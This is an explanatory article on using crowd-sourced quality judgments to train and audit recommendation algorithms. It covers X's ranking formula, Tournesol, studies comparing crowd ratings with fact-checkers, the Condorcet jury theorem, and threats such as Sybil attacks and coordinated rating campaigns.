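# Crowd-sourced judgments of content quality as training and audit data for recommendation algorithms, and how they can be manipulated

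## What a quality judgment is and where it enters a ranking system

A ranking system, or recommendation algorithm, decides which items, such as posts, videos, songs or news articles, a person sees on an online platform and in what order. Most ranking systems learn from engagement signals, which are records of behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time. Some platforms and researchers also ask people which items are good, accurate or worth recommending, and use the answers to train a ranking system or to check what it recommends. These answers are quality judgments, and the people or accounts that submit them are raters. Two projects that rely heavily on quality judgments are Tournesol, a platform where volunteers judge YouTube videos, and Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which users write and rate corrections to posts. Quality judgments can change what other people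 see, so some raters have a reason to falsify them.

### How a ranking system orders items

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic design that commercial ranking systems share, though they differ in detail. The platform first removes items that break its rules. When a person opens the feed, a fast, rough filter cuts what may be billions of remaining items down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate, usually by predicting how this person will respond to it. Many systems finish by comparing the top candidates with each other, for instance to keep one topic from filling the screen.

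X has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow its version closely. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release from the finished timeline back to its inputs. About 1,700 posts enter as candidates. For each one, a model predicts 15 probabilities: that the viewer will like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The base score is a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

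where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of engagement of kind $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that X attaches to that kind. Multipliers then adjust the score (0.75, by default, for a post from an account the viewer does not follow), and filters remove some posts altogether, including anything older than 48 hours.

The probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against users' later behaviour. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weights instead record the platform's own judgment of what each reaction is worth. In 2023 X published weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Under these weights, a hypothetical post with predicted probabilities of 0.30 for a like, 0.10 for a repost and 0.01 for a reply scores 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.385. Another with probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02 scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.34. The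 first post ranks higher, although the second is twice as likely to draw a reply. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the gap would widen, with scores of 0.30 and 0.17.

### Why engagement and endorsement come apart

Li and Gao call this kind of substitution engagement fungibility, meaning that enough quick reactions can make up for a lack of thoughtful ones. They class likes and reposts as quick, and replies and quotations as thoughtful. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility ones. An additive score therefore favours posts linking to low-credibility sources more than a rule requiring some thoughtful response would. In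 Li and Gao's simulations, such a rule narrowed the gap in exposure, while changing the weights did little or widened it. Their classification is questionable, though, because a reply can also be an insult. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a feed that drives engagement by making users fight in the replies.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. *Compass* (2026), a paper on aligning feeds with users' reflections, notes that the two can diverge on social media. The clearest case is passive signals, such as lingering on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* compares lingering to rubbernecking, because people slow down for trashy content that they would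 never choose to share.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between engagement and users' own judgments among 806 users of Twitter (now X). Each user judged the top ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, mixed together. Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the political tweets the algorithm selected less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement therefore gave only a little information about what these users would endorse, and it was misleading for political tweets.

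Platforms' own staff have seen similar patterns. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia, many of whom had found that quality scores fell as predicted engagement rose. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were less likely than average to call the posts with the greatest reach "good for the world", and more likely to call them "bad for the world". Another 2020 finding seems to point the other way. When researchers moved Facebook users to a chronological feed, the share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70%. But Facebook's normal feed already included quality terms, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of engagement ranking alone.

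### Four forms of quality judgment

A quality judgment is a person's deliberate answer to a question about how good, accurate, trustworthy or worth recommending an item is. A like differs because it doesn't answer a stated question. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys could be responding to the awards, the artist or the dress. A platform can use a survey to find out which. It can also survey a random sample of viewers, whereas a small minority of users often produces most of the engagement.

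The wording of the question matters a great deal, because a person can enjoy a video, want more like it and still think it would be bad to show it to millions. "Would you like to see more posts like this?" is about one viewer's feed, while "Should this be widely recommended?" is about everyone's. Milli and colleagues asked the first kind of question, and Tournesol asks the second. Averaging answers to the first measures how popular content is when people stop to think about it. Only the second prompts raters to think about other people.

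The most familiar form of quality judgment is a rating on a scale, such as one to five stars. Ratings are quick to give and easy to average, but raters use the scale differently. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, imagine a mathematics video whose viewers are all extremely rigorous. It could receive a lower reliability score than a sloppier video on another subject because the second video's viewers demand less.

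Asking raters to compare items avoids part of that difficulty. The rater sees two items and indicates which is better, and by how much, so a harsh rater and a generous one can agree. Tournesol collects its judgments in this form. However, a single comparison measures only the relative quality of the two items, so both could be good or both could be bad.

Raters can also judge a source, such as a newspaper or a website, and the ranking system can then apply that judgment to everything the source publishes. Of the four forms, only this one is available as soon as a new item appears. It is also imprecise, because each article gets its outlet's score regardless of the article's own quality.

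In the fourth form, raters judge a correction rather than the item itself. On Community Notes, they say whether a note attached to a post is helpful. That question is narrower than whether the post is good, and perhaps easier to answer, but it leaves most of the feed unjudged, including true but dull posts that need no note and misleading posts that nobody has annotated.

### Training and audit

Quality judgments enter a ranking system as a training signal when engineers optimise the system to fit them or to score well on them. Raters can judge only a small fraction of a large platform's content, so engineers usually train a model on the answers they have to predict the missing ones. They then add the prediction to the weighted sum as another term. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual items. The predictions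 can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

An audit uses the judgments to measure what a ranking system recommends, without changing the system. The study by Milli and colleagues and the code reading by Bekavac and Mayer are both audits, and comparing them shows what raters can add. The released code contains labels such as "slop" and "low quality", which X's language model, Grok, assigns to posts, but it defines neither. An auditor can see from the code that the labels exist, but someone has to judge the posts themselves to find out whether the labeled ones are in fact bad.

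Manipulation does different damage in training and in audits. False judgments in training data can spread, through the model's predictions, to items that no rater ever saw, which researchers call data poisoning. False judgments in an audit don't change the feed, but they may lead the auditor to pass a bad system or fail a good one. Even when every rater is honest, an auditor who scores a system with the same judgments used to train it will mostly learn how well the training went, which is a reason to keep the two sets separate.

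### Threats, from carelessness to campaigns

If 20 people rate a video honestly and their ratings average 4.0 out of 5, five fake ratings of 1 lower the average to (80 + 5)/25 = 3.4. With only four honest ratings and the same starting average, one fake rating of 1 lowers it to (16 + 1)/5 = 3.4. Most items on a large platform have few ratings or none, so the typical target is more like the video with four honest ratings.

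The ways in which ratings go wrong differ in how much organisation they need, and they call for different defences.

- **Noise** needs none. Raters misclick, hurry or misread the question. If their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they tend to cancel as ratings accumulate.
- **Bias** is an error that raters share, so more ratings of the same kind do not remove it. Hoang and colleagues expected young, male, technically minded people to be over-represented on Tournesol. Bias can also sit in the judgments themselves. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility towards the user's own political side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.
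- **Strategic reporting** takes one person with a motive. A rater who believes that the video above deserves a 3 would, by saying so, lower its average from 4.0 to 3.95. By reporting a 1 the same rater lowers it to 3.86. The rater is real and has a real opinion, but has misreported it to gain influence.
- **A Sybil attack** takes one person or group with many accounts that pass for separate people. The five fake ratings in the example could all come from one laptop. Hoang and colleagues point to the scale of the supply: Facebook removed more than five billion fake accounts within a single year.
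- **A coordinated campaign** takes several raters who agree beforehand how to rate chosen items. They may all be real people with one account each, in which case checking identities will not stop them.

These categories are harder to tell apart in practice than in a list. If a video receives five ratings of 1 in the same hour, the ratings alone can't be used to tell whether they came from a campaign or from five subscribers to a newsletter that criticised the video, each of whom watched it and disliked it.

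### The Tournesol argument of 2021

Hoang and colleagues built Tournesol on a general argument about machine learning, which comes down to three premises.

1. Nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because whoever supplies the data can steer the algorithm.
2. A large, secure body of reliable human judgments would remedy this.
3. It is possible to build such a body.

If all three hold, building the dataset is urgent, as Hoang and colleagues concluded. They even wrote that without it, no learning algorithm could currently be safe.

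The first premise is the most plausible of the three as a warning, but it depends heavily on what "uncontrolled" means. A website that invites the public to rate videos is also a source of uncontrolled data until its operators can tell real raters from fake ones. The second premise is stronger than some of the paper's own wording, which calls the dataset a "first step" and an "essential foundation". An essential dataset may still not be enough, and Hoang and colleagues listed as an open problem how best to use the judgments to give a ranking system a safe objective.

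They acknowledged several obstacles to the third premise. No algorithm can protect a system once most of its sources are malicious. There is also no reliable way to prove, at scale, that each account belongs to a different person. As a stopgap, they accepted only email addresses from trusted institutions, which shut out most potential contributors. They also expected that many honest raters would not think through the consequences of promoting a video to millions of people.

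*Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invited criticism of the project a month after its launch. Much of the discussion concerned a claim that the three premises do not depend on. Lê Nguyên Hoang, who led the project, thought it quite likely that YouTube's recommendation algorithm would become an artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, within about ten years. The post's author was less confident but gave three reasons to take the idea seriously: better recommendations are profitable, YouTube has an enormous amount of data on human behaviour, and Google can pay for very large models.

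Commenters replied that a model of that size might cost more to run than its recommendations earned, and that a company actually trying to build general intelligence would get there first. Another commenter asked how far the algorithm could go if it could neither redesign itself nor make its own videos. These objections concern the stakes and don't refute any of the three premises. The post's author similarly defended the project on the grounds that a large set of human judgments would be useful for research even if YouTube's algorithm never became dangerous in this way. General-purpose models developed outside ranking systems have since been moving into them. According to *X algorithm*, X's description of its 2026 code, a model based on Grok predicts engagement.

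A different comment bears on the premises more directly, though its writer was discussing something else. The writer suggested that YouTube recommends polarising political videos because a viewer who gets drawn in may watch many more, so recommending them can be expected to increase total watch time. On that account, the problem is the objective, since the data are accurate and nobody has poisoned them. This shows that controlling the data would not be sufficient, though it does not refute premise 1. It also weighs heavily against premise 2 unless the platform agrees to optimise for the judgments, and the argument gives a platform no reason to agree.

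The most practical objection was to Premise 3. One commenter argued that many ratings have nothing to do with what the labels mean, as when a buyer gives a well-reviewed product one star while still waiting for the parcel. The commenter added that a few trolls with bots could steer the whole system, and proposed a button for disputing other people's ratings, with less weight for raters who could not explain theirs. This would help with confused buyers but might backfire against an organised group, which could use the button on honest raters. Tournesol's side replied that its algorithms were by no means final, and that one purpose of collecting the judgments was to let researchers find better ones.

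## Whether crowds can recognise good content

Keeping trolls and bots out of a rating system achieves little if honest raters can't tell good content from bad. To test whether they can, most researchers compare raters' judgments with those of experts, such as professional fact-checkers. Researchers can also measure how much raters agree with one another, or check whether people's answers match what they would endorse after some thought.

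A crowd can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. People who have all heard the same rumour may agree completely and still be wrong. People also act against their considered judgment. Arechar, Allen and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, asked some participants to judge the accuracy of a set of COVID-19 headlines and others to say how likely they would be to share them. In every country, the answers about accuracy separated true headlines from false ones better than the answers about sharing did, so a log of what these people shared would be a poor guide to what they believed. Yet most participants, when asked directly, said they cared a great deal about the accuracy of what they shared.

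### Ratings of whole outlets

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would ask users which news sources they trusted and favour the broadly trusted ones in its feed. The psychologist David Rand tested this idea with Gordon Pennycook in two surveys, published in 2019. One survey covered 1,010 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The other covered 970 people with demographics similar to those of the United States, recruited through the survey service Lucid. Participants rated their trust in 60 news sources by name, without seeing any articles. The sources included mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites (which give slanted accounts of real events) and fake news sites (which publish blatantly false stories).

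Pennycook and Rand scored each outlet by averaging each party's ratings separately and giving the two averages equal weight, so neither party gained influence from having more people in the sample. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the party averages from one survey, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column here is the midpoint of the two averages.

| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Equal weight |
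|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The parties disagreed about mainstream outlets but hardly at all about hyperpartisan and fake sites. When both parties' ratings were weighted equally, every mainstream outlet scored above every hyperpartisan and fake site, with one exception in the first survey involving Salon. Eight professional fact-checkers also rated the 60 sources in the second survey. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the equally weighted crowd ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

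That figure is easy to overinterpret. According to Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren’t great at judging news sources* (2019), most of the agreement came from the very low scores that both the crowd and the experts gave to hyperpartisan and fake sites, and they disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. A wide gap between good and bad outlets can by itself produce a high correlation. Suppose the crowd and the experts both score 20 outlets an average of one point above the other 40, and their scores within each set are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The correlation across all 60 outlets is still 0.222/(0.222 + 0.16²), or about 0.90.

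The surveys therefore support using crowds to demote the worst outlets, but give much weaker support for using crowds to choose among respectable ones. MIT News also judged that crowdsourcing would probably be less effective at identifying the very best sources.

Experts don't provide a single standard for outlets either. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. The paper reasonably interprets this as broad agreement about relative quality, but ratings of an individual outlet can differ widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pennycook and Rand's fact-checkers gave the news site Common Dreams 0.03 and the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75, so no crowd could match both.

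The Reuters Institute's *Are news outlets viewed in the same way* found a correlation of 0.78 between public trust in outlets and experts' assessments of their accuracy across 23 European countries. Both groups rated public broadcasters highest and gave lower scores to brands that began online. The experts assessed outlets as a whole, so some of this agreement may come from a shared sense of reputation.

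### Ratings of single articles

An outlet's score can't separate its accurate articles from its mistaken ones. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested judgments of individual articles. Facebook supplied links that its algorithms had flagged as popular, about civic or health topics, or likely to mislead. Three fact-checkers researched 207 of the articles. 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence, and spent about 36 seconds on each article. Half of them also saw the publisher's web address. Everyone scored the articles on seven scales, including how true, reliable and unbiased they were, and Allen and colleagues averaged the seven scores.

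The three fact-checkers often disagreed. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.62, and only 0.56 for political articles. When they classified each article as true, misleading, false or impossible to determine, all three chose the same category 49% of the time.

Allen and colleagues drew many random crowds from their raters, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared each crowd's average rating with the average of the three fact-checkers. For crowds of eight who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.58, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.62 between fact-checkers. With 22 raters, it was 0.66.

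This comparison flatters the crowd somewhat. The average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them, and so is easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the others at 0.62, that person's scores would correlate with the average of the three at

$$\frac{0.62}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.62)/3}} \approx 0.72,$$

which is better than the crowd of 22 managed. Still, those 22 people spent about 13 minutes on each article between them and did no research. Allen and colleagues put the cost of a useful rating, from ten people, at about $0.90 per article.

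The crowds did worst on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about. A crowd of 26 raters who saw the publisher scored an article that most of the fact-checkers called true above one that most did not 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 74% and 78% for the others.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported a less favourable result. The study collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular new stories from low-quality sources, all within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that a single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Ordinary crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people with high political knowledge matched it 64% of the time. The best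 machine-learning models built on crowd answers reached 68%, close to the 69.4% benchmark for the stories in that test.

Sanderson and Tucker point to several differences between the studies. Allen and colleagues included mainstream articles, which people may find easier to judge, and showed raters a headline, while Godel and colleagues showed them the whole story. Many of the articles from Facebook were also months or years old, so the facts had been settled. A crowd that is reliable only after the facts have come out would be too late to help a ranking system with a cut-off like X's 48 hours.

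### Results from other countries

*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a review by Cameron Martel and colleagues, found strong correlations between the judgments of crowds and fact-checkers across many study designs. The evidence now extends beyond the United States. In the experiment by Arechar and colleagues, the average of ten people's ratings was higher for a true headline than for a false one more than 80% of the time in all 16 countries. With fifteen ratings, this rose above 90% in almost all of them. Participants in India believed false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom, but ranking can still work when raters are very credulous, because it depends only on the order of the scores. However, the headlines were easy to judge because Arechar and colleagues deliberately chose ones that were clearly true or clearly false.

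The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025), *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. Outside the United States the difference was smaller but still large, at 0.99. Despite the number of countries, only 6% of participants lived in Asia and 2% in Africa, so coverage of those continents is thin.

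People were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. Pfänder and Altay found that people were more sceptical of news that favoured the other side, whether true or false, but found no evidence that they were worse at telling the two apart. Ratings from a crowd of one party would therefore push all of the other party's news down the ranking. Giving the parties equal weight would largely cancel that penalty if both are about equally sceptical of each other's news.

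How accurate a crowd appears can also depend on which experts it is compared with. *Two Fault Lines*, a 2026 study of Community Notes, cites earlier work in which crowds' credibility ratings tracked those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts. Comparing a crowd's ratings with journalists' ratings may therefore overstate how well the crowd judges a video about medicine.

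### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

Individual raters in these studies made many mistakes. The oldest explanation of how a group can nevertheless do well is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right with probability

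$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the group grows. If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 85% with 25 people and about 98% with 101. If $p$ is below one half, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. With $p$ at 0.4, the majority in a group of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

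Real headlines differ in difficulty. Suppose each person is right 67.5% of the time on four fifths of the headlines but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, perhaps because those stories mislead everybody in the same way. Each person's overall accuracy is still 60%, but a majority of 25 now gets about 78% right instead of 85%. Even a very large crowd can't exceed 80%, because the majority is almost always wrong about the misleading fifth.

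*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of how well people match photographs of unfamiliar faces, found that pooling people's judgments helped most on items that individuals got right about 70% of the time. Individuals could already manage the easiest items, and on items where individuals were near chance, the crowd's decision was also near chance.

Most quality scores are averages and not majority votes, but shared errors limit them in the same way. If each rating has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the average of $n$ ratings has variance

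$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

When raters' errors are independent, their correlation $\rho$ is zero, and the variance of the average rating approaches zero as more ratings are added. But the average of a million ratings is no more precise than the average of five independent ones if $\rho$ is 0.2.

Raters can come to share the same errors in several ways. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) lists ideological bias, claims that need specialist knowledge, and herding, in which people follow earlier ratings. A platform can reduce herding by hiding earlier ratings until a person has answered. Specialist claims are harder to deal with because new raters will usually lack the same knowledge.

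Allen and colleagues found that people with more political knowledge, or a greater tendency to reflect, agreed more with fact-checkers. A crowd of 26 such people was not significantly better than a mixed one, but selecting them roughly halved the number of raters needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement, which would save money. Asking raters how sure they are could also help. *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence in a particular judgment predicted accuracy, whereas general self-confidence did not.

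### Familiarity bias

People who do not recognise a source have little to go on except its name, and Facebook planned to discard their trust ratings. Pennycook and Rand found in *Crowdsourcing Judgments of News Source Quality*, an early version of their study, that discarding these ratings would put 30% of mainstream sites below the most trusted fake news site. Most people have never heard of a given fake news site, and those who have are disproportionately people who like it.

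In a hypothetical group of 1,000 raters, 50 know a fake site. Of those 50, 30 are fans who rate it 4 and 20 rate it 1, while the 950 who don't know it rate it 1.5. The site averages 2.8 among those who know it and about 1.6 among everyone. A different 50 raters know a careful local newspaper and all rate it 4, while the other 950 again give 1.5. The newspaper averages 4.0 among those who know it but only about 1.6 among everyone. Counting everyone's ratings therefore gives both sources a low score. Counting only ratings from people who know the source gives the newspaper a high score, but it also gives the fake site a respectable one.

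Rand described the same trade-off to Nieman Lab. To get around it, he suggested showing each person a different random sample of an outlet's headlines before they rate it. This would be slower and more expensive, but people unfamiliar with the outlet would have some evidence to judge it by.

The outlet's name could still influence raters' judgments. In a survey experiment in the Netherlands and Sweden, Strömbäck and Tsfati (2026) found that people trusted identical information much more when it came from a traditional source than from an alternative website or social media. Hiding the name would remove that advantage while only slightly reducing agreement with fact-checkers. When Allen and colleagues showed raters the publisher, the crowd's correlation with fact-checkers rose by only 0.03 to 0.06. Hiding the name therefore seems worthwhile for a platform that wants to give new outlets a chance.

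### Accuracy and what deserves recommending

Fact-checkers can investigate whether an article is accurate, but they have no comparable way to settle Tournesol's question of which videos should be recommended more. An accurate video can be trivial, and a comedy sketch may contain nothing to check. Even with news, Allen and colleagues discarded 299 of the 796 links that Facebook supplied because neither the headline nor the opening sentence made a factual claim.

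The jury theorem does not obviously apply to a question with no agreed right answer, because $p$ is the probability of being right. Researchers can still test whether raters agree with one another, whether they give the same answer a week later, and whether they stand by it after hearing objections. Passing these tests would show that the crowd has a stable opinion. Someone who thinks the crowd has bad taste or bad values could accept this evidence and still object to a ranking based on that opinion.

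Automated ratings could also replace the crowd's judgments of accuracy more easily than its judgments of what deserves recommending. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026) compared three language models' ratings of 47 American and German news outlets with those of experts and the public. The models' ratings consistently matched the experts' but matched the public's less well. The models may have absorbed expert ratings during training, though this might not matter to a platform that wants only a cheap substitute for expert opinion. To learn what its users think should be promoted, however, a platform has to ask at least some of them.

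### Who volunteers to rate

A crowd can judge accuracy well without resembling the population. The raters in the study by Allen and colleagues had an average age of 35, 38% were women and 66% had a bachelor's degree. But when raters judge what deserves recommending, the result depends on who is in the crowd, because different groups can want different things without any of them being mistaken.

The party averages in the table above show how much this can matter. With equal weight for the two parties, Fox News scores 2.8, above the mainstream average of 2.6. If 80% of the raters were Democrats and the platform simply averaged all ratings, Fox News would score 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 2.56 and the mainstream average would be 2.78, reversing the order without any rater changing their opinion. Fake news sites would score 1.86 instead of 1.8 and stay near the bottom. An unrepresentative crowd therefore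 does less harm when a platform uses its ratings to remove the worst content than when it uses them to rank the rest.

Pennycook, Rand and Allen's group all recruited paid participants and decided what they would rate. Volunteers on a public platform select themselves, and often choose the items too. Rand told ZME Science that if people could rate whatever they wanted, the only ones to do it might be those who wanted to game the system. He was more worried that nobody would do it at all, since everyone benefits from the ratings but only the raters do the work. Allen and colleagues note from earlier research that telling paid raters their answers will influence a feed barely changes how well they do, but that result covers people who were asked to rate, not zealots who volunteer.

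Self-selection also means that different items are rated by different crowds. A video about vaccine injuries may attract raters who were already worried about vaccines, so its score will partly reflect who watched it. A platform can correct for this by reweighting groups, as Pennycook and Rand did with Democrats and Republicans, but only for groups that it knows about and that have submitted ratings. The correction also assumes that the Republicans who volunteer resemble those who don't. Equal weighting looks natural in the United States, which has two parties of similar size, but in other countries it may be much less obvious which groups to balance. Allen and colleagues warn that a simple average could let a majority certify falsehoods about an ethnic minority.

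Reweighting also makes the score less precise. If 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans rate an item and each party gets half the weight, the score is only about as precise as one from 36 raters split evenly between the parties. Each Republican's rating then counts nine times as much as each Democrat's, so anyone who wants to move the score has a good reason to register as a Republican.

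## Training a ranking system on quality judgments

Before a crowd's ratings can affect anyone's feed, engineers must decide whether to also use predictions of engagement and, if so, how to combine the two.

The most direct approach is to rank items by their quality scores and ignore engagement, as Tournesol does. This gives raters the most influence possible, but unrated items have no score, which is a severe limit on a platform with billions of videos.

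Rating sources covers far more content. The ranking system can multiply each item's engagement score by the trust score of its source:

$$S_i = E_i \times t_{s(i)}$$

where $E_i$ is the engagement score of item $i$ and $t_{s(i)}$ is the trust score of the source that published it. If a source has a trust score of 0.5, its post with an engagement score of 0.8 falls to 0.4, below a post with 0.5 from a fully trusted source. The source's own posts all shrink by the same factor, however, so its most sensational post still outranks its most careful one.

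Large video platforms mostly take a third route and add a model's prediction of people's quality judgments to the engagement score:

$$S_i = E_i + w\,\hat{Q}_i$$

Here $\hat{Q}_i$ is the predicted quality of item $i$ and $w$ is the weight on quality.

### What the weight on quality does

Three hypothetical videos show how the order depends on $w$.

| Video | Engagement | Predicted quality | Score, w = 0 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 1 |
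|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| News report | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Lecture | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

Below a weight of 0.5, the order doesn't change. The news report passes the prank at 0.5, then the lecture passes the prank at about 0.57 and the news report at about 0.67, fully reversing the original order. An engineer who tried only 0.1 and 0.4 on these videos might wrongly conclude that the quality term was useless.

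Weak predictions further reduce the effect of the quality term. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predictions and people's actual answers. At that correlation, a well-calibrated model's predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers do, so most items get nearly the same predicted quality and the term affects their ranking much less than its weight suggests.

Choosing the weight is mostly trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate which weights would keep the most users in the long run, because experiments can test only a few combinations and observational data are biased. Weights can also differ by topic. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, which gave the other terms more influence over those posts' ranking.

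### Facebook's survey of trust in news sources

In the survey that Facebook announced in January 2018, users said whether they recognised a website and then how much they trusted it, from "entirely" to "not at all" (Nieman Lab, 2018). Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, explained that "broadly trusted" meant trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits, so a publisher would gain little from the trust of a small, devoted readership.

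Facebook also told Engadget (2018) that it would survey a random sample, so nobody could volunteer. Random sampling prevents the easiest attack on a survey open to volunteers, which is to submit an answer from every account the attacker controls. Someone who controls 0.1% of the eligible accounts can expect to supply about 0.1% of the answers, unless fake accounts respond at a higher rate than real people.

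Limited coverage was a weakness. Mosseri described trust as a big signal for publishers that Facebook had data on and no signal at all for the rest. In the formula above, an unrated source would keep a trust score of 1, so a new website publishing false stories would escape the penalty until enough people had heard of it.

Facebook later published guidelines confirming that it demoted "broadly untrusted" publishers, but Press Gazette's *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* noted that Facebook had not explained how demotion worked or how much reach a post lost. Multiplication is therefore only a plausible model of what Facebook did. The change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* shows that the company stopped using the signal in March 2023. The log gives no reason, so the decision is poor evidence about whether the ratings worked. In July 2025 Meta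 removed fourteen more demotion guidelines, including those on advertising farms and sensationalist health content.

### Surveys that train a prediction model

YouTube turned to surveys because clicks and watch time didn't reliably show which videos people valued. People clicked on videos that didn't contain what the title promised, so in 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendations. But people also regretted some of the time they spent watching. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It uses some of these answers to train a model to predict how other viewers would respond, and holds some back to check the predictions.

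The four-star threshold for valued watch time may exclude few videos. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said it was hard to get people to answer anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If nearly every video gets at least four stars, valued watch time is nearly the same as watch time. To address this, one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, with "good" as the second-lowest option and "absolutely outstanding" at the top.

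Viewers may also be very satisfied with an inaccurate video, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat, as YouTube points out. For news and information, YouTube therefore uses trained evaluators to assess videos and channels. They follow published guidelines and consider questions such as what expertise a video needs and what reputation the speaker has. YouTube then trains another model to extend their assessments to the whole site. The evaluators' judgments can override viewers' satisfaction. YouTube's *Recommendations*, the company's current description of the system, still lists both satisfaction surveys and external evaluators. The studies of crowds and fact-checkers suggest that viewers could help judge reliability as well as report their satisfaction.

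Meta now uses a model trained on survey answers to help rank Facebook Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that randomly chosen users are asked "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and train a small model on them, using the main ranking system's existing predictions as inputs. The small model's prediction becomes another term in the final score, which modestly boosts likely matches and demotes poor ones.

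Meta's older rules for guessing people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they identified as matches were correct. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches are still wrong. The survey question is also about personal interest rather than quality, so a viewer who loves conspiracy theories could truthfully give a conspiracy video a 5.

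TikTok asks viewers about harm as well as enjoyment. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes one survey that asks whether viewers liked a video and another that asks whether it was suitable for the platform, with follow-up options such as "hateful" and "spammy". A model predicts how likely a viewer is to choose each option, and the ranking formula adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the usual terms for actions such as likes and follows. A negative weight on "hateful" would lower the ranking of a video that many viewers would probably describe that way. After TikTok launched the model, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

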